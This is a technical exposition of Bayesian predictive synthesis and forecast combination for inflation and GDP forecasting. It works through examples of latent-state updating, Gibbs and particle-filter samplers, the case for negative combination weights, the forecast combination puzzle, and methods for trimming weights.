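Suppose two agents forecast next quarter's inflation. Agent 1 reports a normal density with mean 2 and variance 0.25, and agent 2 a normal density with mean 3 and variance 1. The intercept is 0.1, the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.2, and the residual variance is 0.2. Treating these four numbers as known, the forecast is normal with

$$f = 0.1 + 0.7 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 2.1,$$

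$$g = 0.2 + 0.7^2 \times 0.25 + 0.2^2 \times 1 = 0.3625,$$

where $f$ is its mean and $g$ its variance. If agent 1 had reported a variance of 1, the mean would be the same but the variance would double to 0.73.

Now inflation turns out to be 1.5, which is 0.6 below the forecast. The outcome changes what the decision maker believes about the latent states. For an agent with reported mean $h_j$, reported variance $H_j$ and coefficient $\theta_j$, the state's new mean is

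$$h_j + \frac{\theta_j H_j}{g}\,(y - f).$$

This gives $2 - 0.483 \times 0.6 = 1.71$ for agent 1 and $3 - 0.552 \times 0.6 = 2.67$ for agent 2. Agent 2's state moves further despite its small coefficient because its density is wide. Multiplied by their coefficients, the two moves account for 0.20 and 0.07 of the 0.6 shortfall, and the residual accounts for the remaining 0.33.

The coefficients change as well. Take latent states of 1.7 and 2.7, close to the new means. They imply an outcome of $0.1 + 0.7 \times 1.7 + 0.2 \times 2.7 = 1.83$, which is 0.33 too high. If the intercept and both coefficients have independent errors with variance 0.01 after discounting, each one changes by

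$$\frac{0.01\,F_j}{0.2 + 0.01\,(1 + 1.7^2 + 2.7^2)} \times (-0.33),$$

where $F_j$ is 1 for the intercept and the latent state for an agent. The intercept falls from 0.1 to 0.09, agent 1's coefficient from 0.7 to 0.68, and agent 2's from 0.2 to 0.17.

### The Gibbs sampler

The hand calculation used known coefficients to update the states and then known states to update the coefficients. In practice both are unknown, and their joint posterior has no simple formula. Once the latent states are averaged out, the outcome's variance depends on the squares of the coefficients, as in the expression for $g$, so the posterior for the coefficients is not normal.

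McAlinn and West therefore use a Gibbs sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It alternates between two groups of unknowns thousands of times, drawing each group given the latest draw of the other. The analyst discards the early draws, and the rest behave like a sample from the joint posterior. The sampler starts by drawing a latent state for every agent and every past period from the densities the agents reported.

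Given those states, the model is an ordinary dynamic linear model, and the sampler draws the coefficients in two passes through the data. The first pass, called forward filtering, runs from the earliest period to the latest and repeats the coefficient update above. In each period it widens the uncertainty, compares the forecast with the outcome, and stores the new mean $m_t$ and variance matrix $C_t$, which use only data up to period $t$.

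Backward sampling then turns them into one complete history of the coefficients. It draws the final period's values first and works back through time, drawing

$$\theta_t \sim N\!\left(m_t + \beta(\theta_{t+1} - m_t),\; (1-\beta)\,C_t\, v_t/s_t\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the filter's estimate of the residual variance. With $\beta = 0.95$, each draw is centred 95 per cent of the way from the filter's estimate to the draw for the following quarter. Later data thereby inform earlier coefficients, and the path is smooth. The same backward pass draws the residual variances.

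The sampler then holds this history fixed and redraws the latent states. Given the coefficients, the states in different periods are independent, so the sampler can apply the hand calculation above to each period separately, drawing at random from the updated normal distribution instead of taking its mean. The next round starts by running the filter with the new states.

Agents can report densities that aren't normal. Many econometric models produce Student t densities, which have heavier tails. The sampler treats each Student t density as a normal density with a random variance, and it draws that variance too. If an agent supplies only simulated values, McAlinn and West suggest resampling them with weights that depend on how well each value fits the outcome.

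Each retained draw of the coefficients and residual variance then yields one simulated value for the next period:

1. Draw the next residual variance and coefficients from their random walks.
2. Draw a latent state for each agent from the density it has just reported.
3. Draw the outcome from the normal regression with these values.

The simulated outcomes together form the BPS forecast. Their latent states are drawn directly from the agents' densities because no outcome has been observed yet to correct them. The forecast also includes the uncertainty about the coefficients, which the hand calculation ignored. With the coefficient variances of 0.01 assumed in the example, this raises the forecast variance from 0.3625 to 0.515.

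### Forecasts several periods ahead

Policy makers usually care more about inflation in a year or two than about next quarter. Direct projection is one way to forecast that far ahead. The decision maker simulates the coefficients forward $k$ periods, draws latent states from the agents' $k$-period densities, and then draws the outcome. McAlinn and West call this theoretically correct, but the coefficients and the residual variance still come from a fit to one-period forecasts. An agent that is accurate over a quarter may be badly off over a year, and a residual variance estimated from quarterly errors is usually too small for annual ones. In McAlinn and West's inflation study, four-quarter densities from direct projection had a lower log score than those of any single one of the four agents.

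Their alternative, BPS($k$), changes the data that go into the regression. For $k=4$, it pairs each quarter's outcome with the densities the agents reported four quarters earlier. The equations and the sampler stay the same, but the coefficients now describe how the agents perform when forecasting four quarters ahead, and $v_t$ describes the errors that remain at that horizon. McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues (2017), in *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, apply the method 12 and 24 months ahead. They point out that economists with policy experience may forecast better than statistical models at long horizons but worse at short ones, so weights based on short-term accuracy would favour the wrong source at long horizons.

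The decision maker needs a separate regression for each horizon. McAlinn and West deliberately leave these regressions unlinked, because a model's skill at one horizon may be unrelated to its skill at another. The regressions therefore give no joint distribution for the whole path of inflation. BPS($k$) also updates with a delay, since the newest forecasts with a known outcome are already $k$ periods old.

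Overlapping forecasts also have correlated errors, because four-quarter forecasts made in successive quarters share three quarters of news. The regression treats the residuals as independent, so it tends to count the same surprise several times and understate the uncertainty in its coefficients. For BPS(4), McAlinn and West use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the coefficients change more slowly, and a prior variance for the coefficients that is 10,000 times smaller. Their reason is that the agents' long-range forecasts contain little signal, but both choices also limit how far a repeated surprise can move the coefficients.

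### Agents that duplicate each other

The latent states are independent when the agents' reports arrive, but observing the outcome makes them dependent. In the example worked by hand, their correlation becomes −0.25. If agent 1's state was higher than 1.71, agent 2's was probably lower than 2.67, because the two states together must account for the same outcome.

McAlinn and West use this dependence to look for redundant agents. They use the sampler's draws to compute the variance matrix of the latent states in each quarter, then calculate an $R^2$ for each agent, the share of the variance in its state that the other agents' states can predict. A value near one suggests that the agent adds little. A paired version predicts each agent's state from one other agent's state at a time. Their four inflation models draw on the same few series, and the $R^2$ of each model given the other three was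 high, especially for one-quarter forecasts. The paired values were far lower. The model with the most predictors became less predictable from the others after about 2002.

The measure also depends on how closely the regression fits. In the hand example, the $R^2$ between the two agents is 0.06, but it would be 0.74 with the same agents if the residual variance were 0.01 instead of 0.2. A small residual variance keeps the weighted sum of the states close to the outcome, so all but one of the states nearly determine the last. With four unrelated agents that have equal variances and equal, known coefficients, the $R^2$ of each agent given the other three would approach one as the residual variance went to zero, while the $R^2$ between any two would approach only 0.11. The inflation study shows a similar pattern, so its high values are weak evidence of duplication on their own.

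If two agents always report nearly the same forecast, the data can determine the sum of their coefficients but can barely determine how that sum is split between them. Coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2 then predict about as well as 0.2 and 0.7. The sampler's draws of the two coefficients have a strong negative correlation, and their estimated paths can be erratic. McAlinn and colleagues saw such erratic paths when they combined five vector autoregressions for the US economy. The coefficients for one-month forecasts were most erratic in the calm years before the 2008 crisis, when the forecasts were most alike, and became steadier when the forecasts diverged. A tight prior on the intercept also contributed to the erratic paths. *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis for Dynamic Networks* (2026) warns against interpreting individual weights when agents are nearly collinear. A small coefficient may belong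 to a good agent whose information another agent already supplies.

McAlinn and colleagues also measure how much the outcomes change the reported densities overall, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent states' posterior and those densities. In the hand example the divergence is 0.30, and it would have been 0.07 if inflation had matched the forecast of 2.1 exactly. In the US data it rose sharply around the dot-com bubble, in early 2008 and again after the financial crisis. They suggest that the early 2008 rise reflected early signs of recession. But the calculation used data up to 2015, so it does not show that anyone could have seen the signal in time.

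### When an agent is missing

The standard regression needs a report from every agent in every period, which surveys rarely provide. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's survey since it began. Johnson and colleagues study 16 of the most regular, none of whom responded every quarter. Leaving out an absent forecaster can change the combined forecast even when there is no economic news. If agent 2 in the hand example fails to report, the remaining terms give $0.1 + 0.7 \times 2 = 1.5$ instead of 2.1.

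Johnson and colleagues instead treat the missing agent's state as one more unknown and predict it from the agents who did report. Suppose the decision maker expected states of 2 and 3 from the two agents, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. If agent 1's state is $x_1$, the expected state of agent 2 is $3 + 0.9(x_1 - 2)$, and substituting this into the regression gives

$$0.1 + 0.7x_1 + 0.2\,(1.2 + 0.9x_1) = 0.34 + 0.88x_1 .$$

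When agent 1 reports a mean of 2, the forecast stays at 2.1. Most of agent 2's coefficient has moved to agent 1, and the intercept has absorbed the rest. The forecast variance grows because agent 2's state must now be guessed. Adding a forecaster requires the opposite adjustment, but it is less clear-cut because the decision maker must also choose a prior for a coefficient with no track record.

### The cost of rerunning the sampler

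Every new outcome changes the posterior for the whole history, so users of BPS normally rerun the sampler from the beginning each period. McAlinn and West regard this as a small computational burden for better forecasts. They are right for one quarterly series and a few agents, and both Kobayashi and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues still used MCMC in 2026. The computing time matters more when an analyst wants to test the method over decades of data or compare many settings.

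Masuda and Irie (2023), in *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, timed the sampler by repeating the inflation study with data up to the end of 2022. On a laptop, 10,000 draws took 116 seconds for the first quarter of 1990 and 363.5 seconds for the last quarter of 2022. The time grows in proportion to the length of the history, so running the sampler for all 183 quarters of the synthesis would take about nine hours.

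Their alternative is a particle filter, a form of sequential Monte Carlo. It carries forward a large set of particles, each containing one possible history of the latent states. Because the coefficients are unrestricted, their posterior given such a history has an exact formula, so the filter doesn't need to sample them. Earlier particle filters for combinations with convex weights had to sample the weights. When a new quarter arrives, the filter draws a new latent state for each particle from the agents' densities. It then weights each particle by the density that the particle's forecast gave to the outcome, and resamples the particles in proportion to their weights. With 10,000 particles, each quarter's update took 0.56 seconds on average, however long the history.

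Particle filters tend to degenerate, with a few particles gaining nearly all the weight. Masuda and Irie measure this by the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of particle $i$. It equals 10,000 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Whenever it falls below a threshold, they run the Gibbs sampler once and restart the filter from its draws. The table shows the results for different thresholds over the 183 quarters. The final column compares the filter with a Gibbs sampler of 70,000 draws by the total log density each gave to the outcomes from 1990 on. A positive value means the filter did better.

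| Threshold | Gibbs runs | Total seconds | Log density relative to Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 832 | −2.37 |
| 250 | 2 | 535 | 1.18 |
| 500 | 5 | 1,267 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 2,457 | −0.72 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 6,317 | 0.04 |

All the differences are small for 132 quarters of forecasts, and they do not shrink steadily as the threshold rises. At Masuda and Irie's preferred threshold of 500, the whole exercise took 21 minutes, and the medians and 90 per cent intervals for the coefficients were almost identical to those from the long Gibbs runs. Without the occasional Gibbs runs, even 100,000 particles gave biased and overly narrow posteriors, and the filter failed badly when inflation jumped in the second quarter of 2021.

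With fixed discount factors of 0.95 for the coefficients and 0.99 for the residual variance, BPS adapted slowly to the inflation of 2020–2022, regardless of the algorithm. Masuda and Irie ran 35 pairs of discount factors side by side and used, in each quarter, the pair with the best recent log score. This improved the density forecasts, mostly after 2020. The selected factors fell when inflation jumped, which gave recent data more weight, and later rose again. The 35 runs took about five hours. At the speeds measured above, they would have taken roughly two weeks with the Gibbs sampler.

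## Why the best weights can be negative

BPS lets the regression's coefficients take either sign, so a higher forecast from one agent can lower the combined forecast. The reason this can make sense does not depend on densities. Bates and Granger found it in 1969 for a weighted average of two unbiased point forecasts. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) works out in detail when such weights turn negative.

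### Two forecasts with related errors

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of a weaker and a better forecaster, each measured as forecast minus outcome. The errors average zero, have standard deviations $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$, and have correlation $\rho$. If the weaker forecaster gets weight $w$ and the better one $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

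Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of $e_1 - e_2$, which is positive. The sign of the weight therefore depends on the numerator, which is negative when

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}.$$

Suppose the forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8, which is above the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, 0.5. The weaker forecaster's weight is $(1-1.6)/(4+1-3.2) = -1/3$, and the better forecaster's is 4/3. The combined error has a variance of 0.8, compared with 2.05 for equal weights. Convex weights can't bring the variance below 1, which is the variance of the better forecaster alone. If the weaker forecaster predicts inflation of 5 per cent and the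 better one 4, the combination is $-5/3 + 16/3 = 3.67$, which is lower than both.

The weaker forecaster is useful here because it tends to make the same errors as the better one, but larger. When the better forecaster is one point too high, the weaker one is on average 1.6 points too high. Perhaps both raise their inflation forecasts too much when oil prices rise, and the weaker one overreacts more. If the weaker forecast is above the better one, both are probably too high.

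The size of the correction follows from the same numbers. Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels the outcome, so the gap between the forecasts is $e_1 - e_2$, which has a variance of 1.8. The gap's covariance with the better forecaster's error is $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$. The better forecast is therefore too high by an average of $0.6/1.8 = 1/3$ of a point for every point by which the weaker forecast exceeds it. Here the gap is one point, so the combination subtracts a third of a point from the better forecast of 4.

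The best weight on the weaker forecaster is negative only when that forecaster's error moves more than one for one with the better forecaster's, which is the earlier condition $\rho\sigma_1/\sigma_2 > 1$. Inflation forecasters all miss the same surprises, so their errors are bound to be correlated, but correlation alone is not enough. If each error is a shared surprise plus independent noise, both weights are positive. If the weaker forecaster's error is the better one's plus unrelated noise, the weaker forecaster's best weight is zero because, as Radchenko and colleagues point out, the better forecast already contains everything useful.

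The table keeps the standard deviations at 2 and 1 and varies the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on weaker forecaster | Weight on better forecaster | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 1.57 | 0.54 | 2.15 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |

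A weaker forecaster whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the better one's is exactly as useful as one whose errors are independent. At a correlation of 1, the weaker forecaster's error is always twice the better one's, so if the weaker one forecasts 5 and the better one forecasts 4, the outcome will be 3. These figures assume the variances and the correlation are known. In practice a forecaster must estimate them, and the weights are most sensitive to mistakes in these estimates when two forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate.

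### More than two forecasts

With $n$ unbiased forecasts whose errors have the variance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights that sum to one are

$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The condition for a negative weight has the same form as before. Regress one forecaster's error on the errors of all the others. If the regression coefficients sum to more than one, that forecaster's weight is negative. Radchenko and colleagues give an example with three forecasts whose error variances are 1, 3 and 5 and whose correlations are all 0.9. The best weights are about 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4.

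With two equally accurate forecasters, neither of the best weights can be negative, since that would require a correlation above 1. With more forecasters, one can be. Suppose five forecasters all have an error variance of 1. Four of them make independent errors, and the fifth's error has a correlation of 0.3 with each of theirs. Regressing the fifth's error on the other four gives coefficients that sum to 1.2, and because this is more than 1, its best weight is negative, at −0.08. Each of the others gets 0.27. But the gain is tiny, since the error variance is 0.246, compared with 0.25 from simply averaging the other four forecasts.

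### Three regressions and their assumptions

In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan pointed out that a forecaster can estimate combination weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. They compared three versions of this regression. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) compares those versions with other common restrictions on the weights.

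| Method | Intercept | Weights | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Free | If every forecast were zero, the outcome would be zero on average |
| B | No | Sum to one | The forecasts have no shared bias, and if all rise by one point, so should the combination |
| C | Yes | Free | The average outcome is a linear function of the forecasts |

All three methods allow negative weights. Method B gives the Bates and Granger weights, calculated from past errors. The regression in BPS is method C, except that the coefficients drift over time and latent states replace the point forecasts.

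In the data used to estimate the weights, method C always fits at least as well as A, and A at least as well as B. This follows from the algebra, since each method can reproduce the fit of the more restricted one, and it says nothing about future forecasts. The restriction in method B also has a practical advantage that Diebold identified in 1988. If the weights sum to $S$, the combined forecast error is

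$$(S-1)\,y_t + \sum_j w_j e_{tj},$$

where $e_{tj}$ is forecaster $j$'s error. Unless $S$ is one, part of the outcome itself ends up in the error. Inflation tends to stay high or low for several quarters, so the combination will tend to miss in the same direction for several quarters too. An intercept removes the average of this term but not its persistence.

Many methods also require non-negative weights. Zou and colleagues say this requirement assumes that each forecast is informative and contributes positively to the combination. A forecast can meet the first condition without meeting the second. In the example with weights of −1/3 and 4/3, the weaker forecast is informative because using it cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.8, but it helps only when its weight is negative.

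### Weights on densities and weights on latent states

A linear pool cannot use such weights. Suppose both forecasters centre their densities on zero and report variances of 4 and 1. With the best point-forecast weights, the pool would be

$$-\tfrac13\, N(0,4) + \tfrac43\, N(0,1).$$

At $y=4$ the wider density is 0.0270 and the narrower one is 0.0001, so the pool equals −0.009. The pool is negative wherever $|y|$ exceeds about 2.35, and the total "probability" of that region is −5.5 per cent. The pool's variance is zero.

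This problem arises where a negative weight would be most useful. A negative weight on a narrow density can be harmless if a wider density is large enough to offset it everywhere. But the forecaster that should get a negative weight is usually the less accurate one, and if its density correctly reflects its accuracy, that density will be the wider one. The wider of two normal densities is always larger far enough into the tails, so the pooled density becomes negative there. Mixture synthesis can't use negative weights either, because its weights are probabilities.

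In regression synthesis the coefficients multiply the latent states, which are ordinary numbers. A negative coefficient therefore moves the centre of the normal synthesis function but cannot make its height negative, and the forecast, as an average of such densities, is itself a density. With reported means of 5 and 4, variances of 4 and 1, coefficients of −1/3 and 4/3, no intercept and a residual variance of 0.5, the forecast is normal with mean 3.67 and variance

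$$0.5 + \tfrac19 \times 4 + \tfrac{16}{9} \times 1 = 2.72 .$$

The theory behind BPS leads directly to negative coefficients. When the outcome and the latent states are jointly normal under the decision maker's prior, McAlinn and West give the coefficients as $\theta = M^{-1}r$, where $M$ is the prior variance matrix of the latent states and $r$ holds their covariances with the outcome. Suppose the decision maker has a prior for inflation with mean 2 and variance 4, and expects each agent to name the true value plus an error, with the error variances and correlation of the first example. The coefficients are then −0.28 and 1.11, and the intercept is 0.33. If the agents name 5 and 4, the forecast is centred at 3.39, which is the Bates and Granger value of 3.67 shrunk towards the prior mean of 2. The coefficients sum to 0.83 and the intercept is not zero, although neither agent is biased.

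But negative coefficients can make the forecast from regression synthesis too wide. The method draws the latent states independently, so their contributions to the variance add up whatever the signs of the coefficients. In the example with a forecast variance of 2.72, the latent states contribute 2.22. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the errors of the combined mean have a variance of only 0.8. The residual variance can't correct this because it can only widen the forecast.

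The estimated coefficients are a compromise between those that give the right centre and those that give the right width. If the agents keep reporting variances of 4 and 1, and inflation varies so much over the years that the coefficients must sum to nearly one, the constant coefficients with the best expected log score are about −0.1 and 1.1. Their gain in log score over the better agent is only about a quarter of what an ideal normal forecast would achieve. The conflict disappears if the agents report much narrower densities. BPS can therefore use negative coefficients, but when agents honestly report fairly wide densities, these coefficients will tend to be closer to zero than the theory of point forecasts suggests.

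### Testing the argument against convex weights

McAlinn and West expect BPS to forecast worse with convex weights, which cannot correct the forecasts when all the agents overestimate the outcome. They add that a decision maker can always inspect the estimated coefficients to see whether the data support a restriction.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. If every agent is one point too high, an intercept of −1 corrects the error, and the weights can stay convex. Negative weights would not correct it, because any combination whose weights sum to one is still one point too high.

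When the biases differ, negative weights can remove some of the error, but an intercept works better. Radchenko and colleagues show that if a forecaster can predict that two forecasts will miss in the same direction, the best weights may include a negative value when they must sum to one, even if the remaining errors are uncorrelated. Suppose two forecasts are 3 points and 1 point too high on average, and their remaining errors are independent with a variance of 1. Without an intercept, the best weights are −1/6 and 7/6, and the MSFE is 1.83, slightly below the less biased forecast's MSFE of 2. With an intercept of −2 and equal weights, the MSFE is 0.5. A negative weight may therefore be a sign that the regression lacks an intercept. BPS has an intercept that drifts, so it can also follow a shared bias that changes slowly.

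The best coefficients also need not sum to one. If every agent's forecast is 1.25 times the true value, for example, they should sum to 0.8. The sum can differ from one even when each agent makes the best possible forecast given what it knows. Suppose inflation is 2 per cent plus a wage effect, an energy effect and noise, all independent with mean zero and variance 1. One agent observes only the wage effect and reports 2 plus that effect, and the other does the same with energy. If they report 3 and 2.5, wages add 1 point and energy adds 0.5, so the best combined forecast is 3.5. This combination gives each forecast a coefficient of 1 and includes an intercept of −2 to avoid counting the average rate of 2 per cent twice.

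Both coefficients here are one, and the error variance is 1. Equal weights that sum to one give an error variance of 1.5, and an intercept cannot reduce it because the average of the two forecasts is already unbiased. The combination with coefficients of one lies above both forecasts, although neither coefficient is negative. This resembles the case of two independent experts who both report a probability of 0.8, except that the negative term is the intercept rather than the prior. The intercept acts like a third agent who always forecasts 2 per cent and has a weight of −1.

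Bates and Granger's argument for negative weights is that one agent's errors can exaggerate another's. An intercept cannot correct for this, because the errors average zero, and letting the coefficients sum to less than one recovers only part of the gain. In the example where the prior variance of inflation is 4, the best regression with non-negative coefficients gives the weaker agent a coefficient of zero and the better one 0.8, and its error variance is 0.8. Allowing a negative coefficient lowers the error variance to 0.67. This improvement requires one agent's errors to exaggerate the other's, which is not necessarily true of a group of agents who all overestimate.

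### Negative coefficients in published applications

Published BPS applications give little information about how often negative coefficients occur or how large they are. Chernis (2023), in *Combining Large Numbers of Density Predictions with Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, found a few negative weights when combining euro-area growth forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey, but shows them only in a chart and does not state their size. The regression had constant coefficients and a prior that pulls most of them towards zero while leaving a few large. One forecaster received most of the weight, a handful received some, and nearly all the rest had weights close to zero.

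Chernis offers two explanations for the negative weights. The first is that flexible weights adjust for biases, which is unconvincing for constant biases because the regression's intercept already corrects them. The second is that the decision maker hedges a large weight on one forecaster by "short-selling" a similar forecast, as an investor who holds one share might bet against a closely related one. This is the Bates and Granger argument in financial terms, and it fits a combination in which one forecaster dominates.

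Chernis concludes that the smallest weights were not numerical accidents, because setting them to zero made the forecasts worse, but that test covered both positive and negative weights. Chernis did not compare the regression with a version restricted to non-negative weights, so the study does not show how much the negative weights contributed. The sign of a single coefficient is also weak evidence about an agent when several agents' forecasts are nearly the same.

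McAlinn and West plot the coefficients of their four inflation models over 25 years but do not discuss their signs. They report that the model with the most predictors tended to dominate the one-quarter forecasts, and that BPS sharply reduced the coefficient of the model based on three lags of inflation during the subprime mortgage crisis. Johnson and colleagues show coefficients for selected forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey but also do not say whether any were negative.

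In McAlinn and West's results, the intercept moved further from zero in the four-quarter forecasts than in the one-quarter forecasts, and it rose before and during the subprime crisis, when all the models were forecasting poorly. Johnson and colleagues found that weight shifted sharply from the forecasters to the intercept during the recent surge in inflation. We would expect both patterns if the agents shared a persistent error.

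The intercept can also account for too much of the forecast. When Chernis let the intercept and coefficients drift, the intercept closely followed GDP growth, the forecasters' coefficients became small, and the forecasts of euro-area growth got worse.

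## Keeping unrestricted weights stable

A decision maker usually has only a few dozen past forecasts to estimate the best weights from, and small mistakes can change those weights a lot. The table shows how the best weight on forecaster 1 varies with the standard deviation of forecaster 1's errors and their correlation with forecaster 2's errors, which have a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation | Standard deviation 0.9 | Standard deviation 1.0 | Standard deviation 1.1 |
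|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| 0.99 | 3.89 | 0.50 | −2.78 |

Radchenko and colleagues show that the formula for the best weight has a discontinuity where the correlation is 1 and the variances are equal. A tiny change in the variances there turns a large positive weight into a large negative one. Professional forecasters who read the same statistics are often close to this point. A regression of outcomes on forecasts is also unstable when the forecasts are highly correlated, because the variance of each estimated coefficient contains the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two forecasts. The factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 50 at 0.99.

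### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average forecasts better than weights estimated to be optimal. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. In 2016 Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explained it by pointing out that the usual theory treats the weights as fixed numbers, whereas estimated weights are random. If the estimated weight $\hat w$ has mean $\bar w$ and is independent of the forecasts it multiplies, the variance of the combined error is

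$$V(\bar w) + \operatorname{var}(\hat w)\,\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2),$$

where $V$ is the error variance with a fixed weight. Equal weights need no estimation, so their second term is zero. The estimated optimal weight may be right on average and still lose, if the second term exceeds what it gains in the first. When the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, the two are usually correlated, and the combination can then be biased even if every forecast is unbiased. An intercept absorbs that bias.

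With $n$ past errors, the variance of a least-squares weight is about $V(w^*)/n$ divided by $\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2)$, so the second term is about $V(w^*)/n$ whatever the correlation. When two forecasts are nearly identical, the estimated weight is imprecise, but it multiplies only the small difference between them. With 40 quarters of data, equal variances and a correlation of 0.95, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.49 around its true value of 0.5, yet estimating it raises the error variance by less than 3 per cent.

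Estimation error rises quickly with the number of forecasters. If the errors are normal, estimating weights for $m$ forecasters from $n$ observations raises the error variance by a fraction $(m-1)/(n-m)$. With 40 quarterly observations, the increase is 30 per cent for ten forecasters and 95 per cent for twenty.

Claeskens and colleagues ran a million simulations, each with two forecasters and 30 observations. Each value of the series was $\phi_1$ times the previous value plus $\phi_2$ times the one before that, plus noise. One forecaster used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. Both used the true parameters, so only the weights had to be estimated. The table gives the variance of the combined forecast's error. The middle method makes each weight proportional to the inverse of that forecaster's error variance and ignores the correlation between the forecasters' errors,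 which keeps the weights between 0 and 1.

| $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring correlation | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5 and −0.8 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 0.5 and −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasters were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights did 3 to 4 per cent worse than equal weights, close to what the rough calculation predicts. The estimated weights did up to about 15 per cent better than equal weights when one forecaster was much more accurate. Weights that ignored the correlation did nearly as well as the better of these two in every row.

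Estimation error can therefore explain the puzzle only where the optimal weights would have improved little on equal weights. Claeskens and colleagues refer to work by Elliott on this point. The possible improvement is small when most of each forecaster's error comes from a surprise that all the forecasters share. Suppose ten forecasters share a surprise with variance 1, and each adds independent noise, with variance 0.5 for half of them and 1.5 for the rest. Equal weights give an error variance of 1.10, and the best weights give 1.075. Forty quarters of data are too few to estimate nine free weights accurately enough to achieve that 2 per cent reduction.

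For the two forecasters whose best weights were −1/3 and 4/3, using those weights instead of equal ones cut the error variance from 2.05 to 0.8. Estimating the weights from 40 quarters would raise it only to about 0.82. The forecast combination puzzle is a good reason to distrust many estimated weights on similar forecasters, but it doesn't justify averaging two forecasters when one exaggerates the other's errors.

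### Trimming negative weights

The usual remedy for unstable weights is trimming, which sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the best value for a weight is negative, trimming biases its estimate upwards but also makes it less variable. Radchenko and colleagues ask whether some threshold below zero would balance bias and variance better.

In one of their simulations with two forecasts, the best weight was −0.29 and its estimate had a variance of 0.0125. Trimming at zero removed almost all the variance but left a bias of 0.29. A threshold of −0.26 gave the lowest MSFE, with a variance of 0.0049 and little bias. They prove that the ideal threshold is the best weight itself if the estimate is right on average and the MSFE never falls as the weight rises above its best value. Raising an estimate from below the best weight to that level can only help. But an estimate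 between the best weight and zero is already too high, and trimming it to zero makes it worse.

Radchenko and colleagues compare five ways to apply a threshold when there are more than two forecasts. In their three-forecast example, the best weights are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4. These are the results of each method with a threshold of −0.1.

| Method | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
| Raise low weights to the threshold, then rescale all weights | 1.14, −0.07, −0.07 |
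| Raise low weights to the threshold, then rescale only the others | 1.2, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Shrink low weights in proportion until the lowest is at the threshold | 1.15, −0.05, −0.1 |
| Minimise the error variance with no weight below the threshold | 1.2, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Minimise the error variance with a cap on the sum of absolute weights | 1.1, 0, −0.1 |

The cap in the last row limits the negative weights as a group. Because the weights sum to one, capping the sum of their absolute values at 1.2 keeps the negative weights from totalling below −0.1. A separate floor of −0.1 for each of 40 forecasters would let them total almost −4.

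The test used the European Central Bank's survey from the end of 1999 to mid-2018, with forecasts of inflation, GDP growth and unemployment one and two years ahead. Radchenko and colleagues dropped forecasters with fewer than 24 quarterly responses and scored the combinations on the last 16 quarters. The outcome fell outside the range of all the individual forecasts in more than 80 per cent of periods for GDP growth, and in 37 to 51 per cent for inflation and unemployment. The untrimmed weights were extreme, running from −30 to 25 for GDP growth two years ahead.

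The next table shows the MSFE relative to equal weights for the method that caps the absolute sum of the weights, which did best overall. A value below 1 means the method had a lower MSFE than the simple average. To choose a threshold from past data, Radchenko and colleagues estimated the weights on the earlier part of the available sample and picked the threshold whose weights best forecast the later part.

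| Forecast | No trimming | Threshold of zero | Threshold from past data | Best fixed threshold in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year | 8.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GDP growth, 1 year | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Unemployment, 1 year | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Inflation, 2 years | 3.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GDP growth, 2 years | 5.34 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Unemployment, 2 years | 4.63 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

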